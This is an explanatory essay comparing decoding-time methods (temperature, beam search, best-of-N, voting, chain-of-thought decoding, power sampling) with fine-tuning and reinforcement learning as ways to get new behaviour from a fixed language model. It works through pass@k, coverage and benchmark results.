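# Decoding-time methods and fine-tuning as ways to get new behaviour from a language model

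## How a fixed model produces text

Decoding-time methods and fine-tuning are two ways of changing what a large language model writes. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights (the numbers learned in training). A decoding-time method leaves the weights alone and changes the procedure that turns the model's output into text. This procedure can be changed on its own because the model outputs a set of probabilities, and a separate, much simpler program uses them to pick the words.

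A model handles text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of a word. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 100,000 of them, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. These next-token probabilities also settle how probable any whole text is. For a text of three tokens, the chain rule of probability gives

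p(x₁x₂x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁x₂)

where the bar means "given". Longer texts just add factors, and if there is a prompt, every factor is conditional on the prompt as well. So any particular long text has a minute probability: 500 tokens at 0.9 each multiply out to about 10⁻²³. Nor can anyone look through all possible texts for the best one, since a vocabulary of 100,000 already allows ten billion texts of two tokens. Decoding has to choose without looking at most of the options.

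### Choosing one token at a time

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) divides each decoding step into two stages. The program first reshapes the next-token probabilities, then draws one token from the result. In ordinary sampling, the first stage leaves the probabilities unchanged. The program draws a token in proportion to its probability, appends it, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats this until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. By the chain rule, this is equivalent to drawing a whole text from the model's distribution over texts. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time.

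The temperature, τ, controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. The program raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 1 this is ordinary sampling. Lower values favour likely tokens more strongly, and as τ approaches 0 the method becomes greedy decoding. Two other common methods exclude unlikely tokens instead. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

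In *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of the field, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) collect evidence that greedy decoding gets stuck repeating itself, while plain sampling drifts into incoherence because models put a little too much probability on tokens that make no sense. Greedy decoding and low temperature also share a less obvious fault, which Karan and Du (2025) illustrate with two-token texts in *Reasoning with Sampling*. A slight variation on their example makes the arithmetic easy.

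Suppose a model's first token is either "a", with probability 0.40, or "b", with probability 0.60. After "a" only one completion is possible, so that answer has probability 0.40. After "b" there are three equally likely completions, at 0.20 each. Greedy decoding picks "b", because 0.60 beats 0.40, and ends with a 0.20 answer although a 0.40 answer exists. Lowering the temperature makes things worse:

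| Decoding | Chance of the answer starting with "a" | Chance of each answer starting with "b" |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, τ = 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Sampling, τ = 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Sampling, τ = 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Greedy | 0 | 1 for one of them, 0 for the others |

Lowering the temperature makes this toy model produce its most likely text less often, although people often lower it to get more likely text. This happens because, as *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) explains, the rescaling is done separately at each step, without accounting for how a token affects the probabilities of the tokens after it. The toy model's numbers were chosen to show this effect. When the most likely token at each step does lead to the most likely text, greedy decoding finds that text.

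Beam search is the classic fix. The program keeps a fixed number of partial texts (the beam width), extends each by every possible token, and keeps the most probable results. With a width of two, it keeps both "a" and "b" in the toy model, compares probabilities of 0.40 and 0.20 one step later, and returns the text with 0.40. This takes more computation and can still miss the likeliest text, since its opening may drop out of the beam early. Each extra token can only lower the total probability, so implementations often adjust the score for length, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes.

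A decoder that always finds the most probable text can produce bad output. Welleck and colleagues describe a 2019 machine translation experiment by Stahlberg and Byrne in which an exact search for the most probable translation often returned the empty string. One explanation their survey reports is that the most probable output can be atypical. For example, if a coin lands heads 51% of the time, the single most probable result of 100 flips is 100 heads, even though such a run would be very unusual.

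Probability can also be a bad guide to correctness. In *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment*, Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues (2022) imagine a model trained before Joe Biden took office and a user who asks for the shortest first name of any US president. Greedy decoding gives "James", because "Ja" is the most likely opening. Beam search finds "John", the most likely answer overall. The correct answer is "Joe", but the model gives it very little probability, so a better search for probable text only makes a wrong answer more certain.

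### Choosing among whole answers

Other methods let the model finish several answers and then choose one. In best-of-N, the program samples N answers and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest. The scorer may be a model trained to predict human approval, a set of software tests, or the probability that the model itself gives the answer. Four samples from the toy model include the "a" answer at least once 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴), and a scorer that uses the model's probability would then select it. But best-of-N can return only an answer that the model has sampled, so even a perfect scorer doesn't help if all N answers are wrong.

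Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, needs no scorer. The program samples several worked solutions, takes the final answer from each, and returns the most common one. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *DeepSeekMath* on a small mathematics model, with 64 samples per problem. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, accuracy rose from 51.7% for single answers to 60.9%.

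In the toy model, voting can also favour a different answer from the one in the most likely text. Suppose the three texts that start with "b" are different derivations of the same number, and the "a" text arrives at another number. The "a" text is the most likely text, at 0.40, but the number shared by the "b" texts is the most likely final answer, at 0.60. Beam search returns the "a" text, while voting returns the "b" answer, given enough samples. Greedy decoding misses the most likely text but gives the same answer as voting. The probabilities don't establish which answer is correct, so judging a decoding method depends partly on testing it, and the results vary from task to task.

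### Fine-tuning

All of these procedures can run on a base model, which is trained only to predict text. It continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and bits of web-page clutter. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

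Fine-tuning by imitation uses the same objective as the original training. Developers collect examples of good behaviour, such as questions with well-written answers, and adjust the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each token of those answers. The answers can come from people or from a stronger model, so they may contain text that the model being trained would almost never have produced.

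In reinforcement learning, the model samples complete answers, something scores them, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. In the form that made ChatGPT possible, the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences. For mathematics and programming, developers have largely moved to checkable rewards, in which a fixed program determines whether the answer is right. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists unit tests, answer verifiers and theorem provers among these programs.

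The common algorithm for this is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in the DeepSeekMath paper. An older method, PPO, trains an extra network, the critic, to estimate how well the model should do on each problem, so that the algorithm can account for difficulty when it judges a result. Instead of using a critic, GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average score as the baseline. If two answers out of eight are correct and a correct answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25. The correct answers then count as 0.75 above average and the wrong ones as 0.25 below it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights accordingly. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the question provides no training signal. Because the critic is typically as large as the model, removing it roughly halves the memory and computation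 that training needs, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026).

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, GRPO raised an already fine-tuned model's score on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%, and voting then raised it to 60.9%. The decoding method added more than the reinforcement learning on this benchmark, but it multiplies the computation for every problem by 64, whereas training happens only once.

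Fine-tuning also changes how much the choice of decoding method matters. In *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested 14 decoding methods on two versions of Llama 2, tuning each method's settings to each task. On a set of short Python exercises, the base model scored between 7.8% and 21.2% depending on the method, while the fine-tuned chat version scored between 16.0% and 21.6%. One likely reason for the narrower range is that the chat version concentrates its probability on fewer tokens, which leaves fewer plausible alternatives. The base model's wide range somewhat overstates the benefit of choosing a good method, because greedy decoding, the default, already scored 17.8%. Most of the range comes from methods that did worse than that, and the best method gained 3.4 points.

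### What is not decoding

Prompting and activation editing also steer a model without training it. IBM's *Steering Controls*, the documentation for a software toolkit, sorts methods by what they alter: the prompt, the weights, the hidden states or the decoding. Prompting changes the text that the model conditions on, which changes its probabilities. Activation editing changes the hidden states, the intermediate numbers that the model computes between input and output, for instance by adding a fixed set of values that pushes the text towards a certain style. Decoding begins only after the model has computed its probabilities. Removing a prompt, an activation edit or a decoding method restores the original behaviour at once, whereas the effects of fine-tuning remain until someone reloads the old weights.

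An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop, lets it use tools such as a search engine, a calculator or a code interpreter, and adds the results to the model's context. Much of what an agent achieves may therefore rest on information that the model never had. Agents can overlap with decoding methods, because a scorer can also be a tool. A program that runs software tests only to pick the best of ten finished answers is doing best-of-N. If it also feeds the error messages back so that the model can revise its code, it is a simple agent.

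Sources classify these methods differently. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, separate decoding from prompting and from the editing of internal states, much as IBM does. But IBM classifies majority voting as prompting, and Josifoski and colleagues count prompting as a decoding strategy. The labels matter less than testing each change separately, because if an experimenter changes the prompt and the decoding together, nobody can tell which produced the improvement.

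### The case for decoding

In *NEUROLOGIC DECODING*, Lu, West and colleagues (2020) argued early on that the field relied too heavily on fine-tuning. They noted that training on examples makes similar text more probable, but the improvement may come from learning the style of the examples rather than the rule they follow. With a decoding algorithm that enforced word-level rules directly, models without task-specific training often beat fine-tuned models that used ordinary decoding. They took this as evidence of "the promise of inference-time algorithms".

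Six years later Wang and colleagues go further and describe a shift across the field towards controlling models through decoding. Welleck and colleagues are more guarded, because some decoding methods exist to compensate for faults that better models may not have, and because developers who can write down a reward can often fine-tune the model towards it and go back to plain sampling. The dispute is over how far better decoding can take a fixed model beyond what it does reliably by default, what training adds that decoding cannot, and which gives firmer control over the output.

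## What counts as adding a capability

The argument that better decoding can make a fixed model do something new has three premises:

1. The model gives some probability to the outputs that people want, although default decoding seldom returns them.
2. Something available at generation time can tell those outputs from the rest.
3. A procedure can use that signal at an acceptable cost.

If all three hold, changing only the decoding method can make a rare behaviour reliable. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *Large Language Monkeys* to explain why repeated sampling works. They consider the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, how often a system can pick out the correct samples, and whether the number of samples is affordable.

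The claim that the model gives an output some probability is nearly always literally true, because the formula that converts a model's scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero. Brown and colleagues note that a model that gives every possible text some chance would solve every problem given unlimited samples. The argument therefore depends on how much probability the model gives the output.

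### How rare is too rare

Suppose each sample from a model has probability p of solving a certain problem. The chance that k independent samples all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The first three rows below use real values of p from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). They are for three programming exercises and Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing software.

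| p | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| one in a billion | 0.0000001% | 0.000001% | 0.00001% | 0.0001% |

If each sample has a small probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 63% with 1/p samples and about 95% with 3/p. A 95% chance therefore takes about 3,000 samples when p is 0.001 and about 3 billion when p is one in a billion. Brown and colleagues list a price of $0.0072 for one attempt at a software issue by a cheap 2024 model. At that price, a billion attempts would cost $7.2 million and, if p were one in a billion, would have about a 63% chance of fixing the issue.

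In practice p is unknown, and putting an estimate from a few samples into the formula gives a biased result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead draw more than k samples and calculate the share of all possible groups of k that contain a correct one. If one sample out of 200 is correct, half of all groups of 100 contain it, so the estimate of pass@100 is 50%. The simple formula with p = 1/200 gives 39%.

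Averages across a benchmark can mislead too. A model that always solves one problem and never solves another has an accuracy of 50%, however many samples it draws. A model with an even chance on each problem also has an accuracy of 50% with one sample, but has a 99.9% chance of solving each problem at least once in ten samples. The value of p depends on the sampling temperature as well as the weights. For one small version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred, because higher temperatures give more varied answers.

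Researchers describe this in terms of coverage, the probability a model gives to good answers, which determines how many samples a program needs to find one. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) define it formally by how often a source of good answers produces one that the model is at least N times less likely to produce. They prove that best-of-N, with a scorer that recognises success, does well when this happens rarely and badly when it happens often.

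A wanted behaviour is reliable if default decoding produces it nearly every time, reachable but rare if a manageable number of samples would probably include it, and otherwise out of practical reach. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, propose numerical boundaries. They count a problem as feasible if its success rate p is at least 1/8, because eight samples then contain at least one correct answer on average. They count it as effectively impossible if p is below about 0.023, roughly the highest success rate that is still plausible after 128 failures in a row.

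Both numbers depend on the chosen budget. Few users would call a model reliable at p = 1/8, where a single answer is wrong seven times out of eight and all eight samples fail 34% of the time. A problem with p = 0.001 counts as impossible on this scale, although a thousand samples would solve it more often than not.

Brown and colleagues found examples of both rare and unreachable behaviour. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of a set of MATH problems with one sample each, and 57% when a problem counted as solved if any of 10,000 samples was correct. On a competitive programming benchmark, none of the Pythia models, including one 75 times as large, solved a single problem in 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because Pythia's training data contained too little code.

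The 57% may include lucky guesses, since this test checks only the final answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to grade-school problems by a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the larger model's successes, but it could still explain those of Pythia-160M on harder problems.

### Recognising a good answer

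Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples is correct, so it assumes there is a way to identify the correct one. Without one, drawing more samples doesn't make the chosen answer more likely to be correct. If each sample has a 0.001 chance of being correct, a program that draws a thousand and picks one at random is still right only one time in a thousand.

The gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it can be large. A fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of Chen, Tworek and colleagues' exercises with a single sample. With 100 samples, choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token raised this to 44.5%, while choosing one that passed the unit tests raised it to 77.5%. Selecting by the model's own probabilities therefore gave about a sixth of the improvement that selecting by unit tests did. Brown and colleagues found a wider gap on MATH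 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the best result from voting or a reward model rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Rare correct answers are hard to recognise because even a good checker makes mistakes. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p = 0.001, and a checker passes every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. A thousand samples then contain about one correct answer and ten wrong ones that pass. An answer picked at random from those that pass is correct about 9% of the time, and this stays true with a million samples. To be useful, a checker has to pass wrong answers less often than the model produces correct ones.

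Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a related limit for scorers that give a grade. However much computation a procedure uses, in the worst case its answer falls short of the best available quality by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

Here ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the model's own samples, and C measures how poorly the model covers good answers. If there is a single good answer, C is 1/p. With p = 0.001, a typical scoring error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 can lower quality by about 0.08. The loss can be larger than the typical error because a scorer can be accurate on the answers the model usually gives and still be badly wrong about the rare good one. This is a worst case, so a particular scorer may do much better.

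A program needs far less work to find a correct answer if it has a signal that works on partial answers, not only on finished ones. Wang, Li and colleagues consider a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right with probability 0.3. If the steps are independent, the whole answer is right with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, and a program needs around 410 complete attempts on average. If something can check each step, the program can retry only the step that failed, and it needs about 17 attempts at single steps on average. With 20 such steps, it needs about 29 billion complete attempts if it can check only finished answers, and about 67 attempts at single steps if it can check each one.

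The number of samples needed therefore depends on the kind of signal as well as on the model. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) find something similar in a simplified mathematical model of training. They call coverage "a form of hidden knowledge" and show that poor coverage of whole answers forces a learning algorithm to draw many samples. Under extra assumptions, exploring step by step makes the number of samples depend on coverage of single tokens instead.

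Several samples from a cheap model can also cost less than one from a better model. In Brown and colleagues' comparison on real software issues, five attempts per issue with the cheap model solved 29.62% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, solved 26.70% for $51. Each attempt was an agent run, and the five-attempt figure relies on the benchmark's own tests to identify a successful attempt. A developer with a new bug would often have to write such tests first.

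### Complete solutions and component skills

The five-step example shows that a model can have most of what a task needs and still almost never complete it. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) turns this distinction into two measurements. Qu aims to predict what reinforcement learning can do for a given model, but the measurements also help show what decoding can draw on.

Full-solution support is how readily sampling from the model produces complete, correct solutions within a feasible budget. Qu measures it as pass@k at the largest k the experimenter can run. A result of zero does not show that the model gives the solution zero probability, and a different decoding method or a larger budget could change the result.

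Coverage of component skills is how well the model carries out each step when it does not have to put the steps together. The experimenter breaks a known solution into steps, gives the model the correct intermediate result, states which operation comes next, and records how often the model performs it correctly. The score is that of the weakest step, because one unreliable step can block the whole solution. Combining the two measurements gives four regions:

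| | Component skills present | Component skills missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete solutions turn up** | Amplification: the behaviour exists and needs to become more frequent | Diagnostic mismatch: the measurements conflict and need checking |
| **Complete solutions do not turn up** | Composition-limited: the model has the parts but does not assemble them | Acquisition-limited: the model lacks at least one part |

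In the amplification region, choosing among samples may be enough. In the composition-limited region, this fails because no sample shows the desired behaviour, but guiding the model at each step might still produce it. In the acquisition-limited region, decoding can succeed only if it adds the missing skill from another source.

Qu proposes testing for a composition problem by giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how much more often it finishes. A large improvement suggests that the model can carry out the steps but struggles to plan or connect them, whereas in the five-step example errors only accumulate. In Qu's training experiments, some models performed two operations almost perfectly when tested separately but never solved the test problems that combined them, even though multiplying the success rates would predict near-certain success.

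If a model solves a task but fails questions about its individual steps, this usually indicates a fault in the test. The model may have solved the task another way, memorised the answer or guessed it, or the questions may be badly designed. Real problems also have many valid solutions, so the experimenter partly chooses which steps count as necessary. Qu treats the borders between regions as gradual, and leaves open whether measuring component skills improves predictions beyond measuring full-solution support.

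### Where the information comes from

Decoding methods can take guidance from the model's own probabilities, explicit rules, a score, or a second model. Only the first adds no outside information. When a program samples 100 answers and keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, any improvement comes from information already in the model. Any of the other three may contribute some of the improvement itself.

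Random typing with a perfect checker satisfies both the premise about probability and the premise about recognition. Given enough time, it will produce any correct answer of limited length. Information theory gives a rough way to divide the credit between the generator and the checker, because singling out an outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. If a program picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, the checker has to provide all of the roughly 332 bits needed to find a particular 20-token answer. If a language model gives the same answer a probability of 0.001, the checker has to provide only about 10 bits. The model provides the other 322, which is why sampling from it is practical when random typing is not.

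A decoding rule, such as a grammar for a data format, may allow only one token at some position. The decoder then outputs that token whatever probability the model gave it, so the model contributes nothing there. If the grammar allows only one token at every position, its author has written the whole text. More often, the rule fixes the brackets and field names, and the model chooses the values. The rule then ensures that the format is valid, but whether the values are right still depends on the model.

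The scorer that guides decoding can already contain the answer. In a machine translation experiment, Josifoski and colleagues built a scorer that compared candidate translations with the correct reference translation, then gradually mixed in a wrong reference until the score became useless. With the accurate scorer, a guided form of beam search produced almost perfect translations. The experiment was a sensible way to study how decoding responds to better or worse guidance, but it does not show that the system could translate a text with no existing translation. Codex's 77.5% with unit tests has a milder version of the same problem, because the same tests selected and graded the answers.

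Still, recognising an answer doesn't require already having it. A proof checker can confirm a proof that nobody has written before, because checking each step is much easier than finding the proof. The test is whether someone could build the scorer without first solving the task.

A second model can supply the skill. If a decoding method adds the two models' scores and gives the second one enough weight, the output is what the second model would have written. The first model has gained nothing, and running the second model alone would show this. More generally, an experimenter can check where a skill comes from by replacing the main model with a weaker one while keeping the guidance, then by removing the guidance while keeping the main model. Brown and colleagues' programming results include a comparison of the first kind. With the same tests and the same number of samples (10,000), Gemma-2B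 solved 7.1% of the problems and every Pythia model solved none, so the tests alone could not have produced the difference.

### The model or the whole system

When better decoding makes a behaviour reliable, it is unclear whether the model already had the capability or whether the capability belongs to the model and decoder together. Harding and Sharadin point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that researchers test for capabilities without having examined what it means for a model to be able to do something.

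The best argument for crediting the model is that the decoder is often generic. The same few lines of code for sampling and selecting answers work with one model and fail with another, so the difference must lie in the weights. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers related evidence that transferring a capability into a model by editing its activations works best when the capability is already dormant in that model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) likewise treats pass@k with many samples as a measure of what a model could solve.

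However, a model without a decoder does not write anything. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, says the bare model "doesn't do anything until it is embedded in a larger system". Greedy decoding is also such a system, so the model alone has no natural behaviour to compare with the improved version. People also seem to expect a capability to be reliable. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across similar tests, and treats a single failure as an observation that could have many causes. By the same reasoning, one success in a thousand samples establishes very little, and the stable pattern appears only once a checker and a sampling budget are in place.

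Philosophers have distinctions for similar puzzles about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player who has a general ability to serve but cannot do so now without a racquet and a ball. It also describes someone who rolls a six with a fair die. They were able to roll it in a weak sense, but they had no control over the result. The entry reserves "ability" for agents, so applying it to a language model is at best an analogy.

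People who credit the capability to the model tend to compare it to a tennis player without a racquet, who already has the skill and only needs the means to use it, which decoding provides. When the right answer has a probability of 0.001, a die is often the better comparison, because the model produces that answer occasionally but nothing in default decoding favours it. But a model that gives a 20-token answer a probability of 0.001 has given almost every alternative a much lower one, whereas a die gives every outcome the same probability.

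We can therefore accurately credit the model with coverage and the whole system with reliable performance, as long as we name the checker and the sampling budget. If a model writes a valid proof once in a thousand attempts, a system that draws 3,000 samples and runs a proof checker on them can deliver a valid proof about 95% of the time. Without the checker, the user would have no quick way to find the three or so valid proofs among the 3,000.

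## Decoding by the model's own probabilities

The cleanest test of the case for decoding uses only the fixed model's own probabilities, with no rule, scorer or second model. Researchers have mainly tried two such methods. Chain-of-thought decoding generates several texts and keeps the one whose final answer has the largest probability margin over its alternatives. Power sampling favours texts that are probable as a whole.

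### Chain-of-thought decoding

A chain of thought is working that a model writes out before its final answer. Models solve more problems when they produce one, and developers usually get it by asking for it in the prompt or by fine-tuning on worked examples. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, tried to get it from decoding alone. They gave base models a question followed by "A:" and nothing else. Greedy decoding usually went straight to an answer, often a wrong one, but worked solutions often appeared when the text began with a less likely token. Their method makes use of this:

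1. The program takes the ten most likely first tokens.
2. It continues from each one with greedy decoding, which gives ten complete texts.
3. It finds the final answer in each text, such as the last number in the solution to a maths problem.
4. At each token of that answer, it subtracts the probability of the second most likely token from that of the most likely one, and it averages these differences.
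5. It returns the answer with the highest average.

The score in step 4 is

Δ = (1/n) × Σ (p₁ − p₂)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer, the sum runs over those tokens, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely token at each position.

In one test question, glasses cost $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of that price, and the task is to find the price of 16 glasses. The right answer is $64. Greedy decoding gave "$60.00" with a score of 0.029, and several of the other texts also gave 60, so a majority vote would have picked 60. The text that started from the tenth most likely first token included the working, reached $64 and scored 0.994. Its margin is probably wide because written working largely determines which number comes next, while a direct answer is closer to a guess. The highest-scoring text contained a chain of thought for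 88 of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for Mistral-7B, a small open model, and PaLM-2 Large, a Google model from 2023.

| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Majority vote over 10 samples | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Chain-of-thought decoding, 10 texts | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| Instruction-tuned version of the model | 31.2% | 67.8% |
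| Greedy decoding with a prompt that asks for steps | 17.5% | 75.1% |
| That prompt plus chain-of-thought decoding | 48.4% | 87.0% |

The instruction-tuned versions had been fine-tuned on questions with good answers, which for PaLM-2 included many chains of thought. This decoding method closed 86% of the gap between the base model and the tuned one for PaLM-2 Large, and 71% for Mistral-7B. Ordinary sampling from Mistral-7B at a temperature of 0.7 scored 7.5%, below greedy decoding, because the first token nearly always began a direct answer and the rest of the sample usually continued it.

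For PaLM-2 Large, though, a prompt worked better than the decoding method and required generating one text instead of ten. The decoding result is good evidence that the base model could already reason through these problems, but weaker evidence that decoding is the best way to get it to do so. Wang and Zhou had a scientific reason to avoid prompts, because a prompt with worked examples can teach the model a method it would not have used otherwise, while their decoding procedure cannot.

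The gains shrank as problems got longer. One task asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it. The method raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 70% to 94% with two people, but only from 48% to 55% with four, which is little better than guessing. The model produced correct reasoning chains when a solution needed one or two steps but struggled when it needed three or more. On these longer problems, the first premise of the argument, that the model gives the wanted output a usable amount of probability, was failing.

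The method also needs an answer that a program can locate and compare, such as a number. *GCoT-Decoding* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to questions with free-form answers. Its program starts a text with each of the first tokens ranked 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on up to 89, because the top few often lead to near-copies of the same mistake. If the probability of a chosen token is below 0.2, the program goes back a step and tries two alternatives. It then adds "So the answer is:" to each text and computes the margin on what follows, giving more weight to texts with longer working. It groups answers with similar meanings and returns one from the group with the highest total.

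With the new method, 54.6% of Gemma-7B's responses on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, contained the right phrase, compared with 42.8% with greedy decoding. On GSM8K, the new method did worse than the original on Mistral-7B (18.0% against 21.9%) and Gemma-7B (21.8% against 25.4%), but better on Llama-3.1-8B (41.7% against 36.3%). Most of the gain comes from combining varied first tokens with grouping. When Luo and colleagues skipped the grouping and returned the single highest-scoring text, the SQuAD result fell to 41.9%, slightly worse than greedy decoding. But a separate small model judges which answers are similar, so the method no longer tests only what the main model's probabilities can do.

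### The power distribution

Chain-of-thought decoding scores only the tokens of the final answer. Power sampling uses the probability of the whole text. It raises this probability to a power α above one and rescales the results to sum to one:

π(x) = p(x)^α / Z

Here p(x) is the model's probability for the text x, and Z is the sum of p(x)^α over all possible texts. At α = 1 this is ordinary sampling. As α grows, the most probable texts get a larger share of the total probability.

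Power sampling and lowering the temperature both raise probabilities to a power, but power sampling does this to whole texts, while temperature acts on one token at a time. The toy model from earlier has one text that starts with "a", at 0.40, and three that start with "b", at 0.20 each. With α = 2, power sampling gives the "a" text a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 and each "b" text 0.20² = 0.04. The weights add up to 0.28, so it returns the "a" text 57% of the time. The matching temperature, τ = 1/α = 0.5, also gives "a" a weight of 0.16 as the first token, but it gives "b" 0.60² = 0.36, so the "a" text comes out only 31% of the time.

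| Chance of the "a" text | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power sampling | 40% | 57% | 84% |
| Token temperature 1/α | 40% | 31% | 16% |

The two methods do the same operations in a different order. Temperature adds up the probabilities of all the texts that could follow "b" and then squares the sum, which gives (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20)² = 0.36. Power sampling squares each text's probability first and then adds, which gives 0.20² + 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.12. Temperature therefore favours a token with many continuations of middling probability, while power sampling favours a token with a few highly probable ones. Karan and Du, who proposed power sampling for reasoning, argue that this preference suits problems in which one early choice can commit the model to a bad approach.

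### Drawing from it

A program can compute p(x) for any given text, but it can't compute Z, which would require a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du get round this with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a method that physicists published in 1953. It starts with any text and repeatedly proposes changes to it:

1. Choose a random position in the current text x.
2. Keep everything before that position and let the model regenerate the rest, which gives a new text x′.
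3. Compute the acceptance probability, A = min(1, [p(x′)^α / p(x)^α] × [q(x) / q(x′)]), where q is the probability that the regeneration step would produce each version.
4. Switch to x′ with probability A, and otherwise keep x.
5. Repeat.

Z appears in the weights of both texts, so it cancels in step 3. The second ratio corrects for regeneration producing some texts more often than others. As the program runs longer, the chance that it currently holds a given text approaches that text's probability under the power distribution.

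If each round in the toy model regenerates the whole text by ordinary sampling, with α = 2, then A simplifies to the smaller of p(x′)/p(x) and 1. The program always accepts a move from a "b" text to the "a" text, because 0.40/0.20 is more than 1, and it accepts the reverse move half the time. The chance of holding the "a" text starts at 40%, rises to 52% after one round and 56% after two, and settles at 57%.

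Real texts have so many possible variants that the plain algorithm could take impractically long to settle, so Karan and Du build the text in blocks of 192 tokens. After generating a block, the program runs ten rounds, each time regenerating the text from a random earlier position to the end of that block, and then moves on to the next block. It regenerates with the same model at temperature 1/α. The procedure returns one text and does not check whether the answer is right.

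The number of tokens it generates, as a multiple of ordinary sampling, is about

N × T / (4 × B)

for N rounds per block, a text of T tokens and blocks of B tokens. Their answers to MATH problems averaged 679 tokens, which gives a factor of 8.84. The factor grows with length, so an answer of 3,072 tokens, the longest they allowed, would cost about 40 times as much as an ordinary one. They compare the cost on a benchmark to one pass of GRPO training over the same number of problems with eight samples each, but power sampling incurs it again for every new question.

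### Results against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du tested three small models with α = 4. They used MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH; HumanEval, the 164 programming exercises that OpenAI wrote to test Codex; and GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. For comparison, they used versions of the same models trained with GRPO on MATH problems. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, with one answer per question.

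| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
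| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

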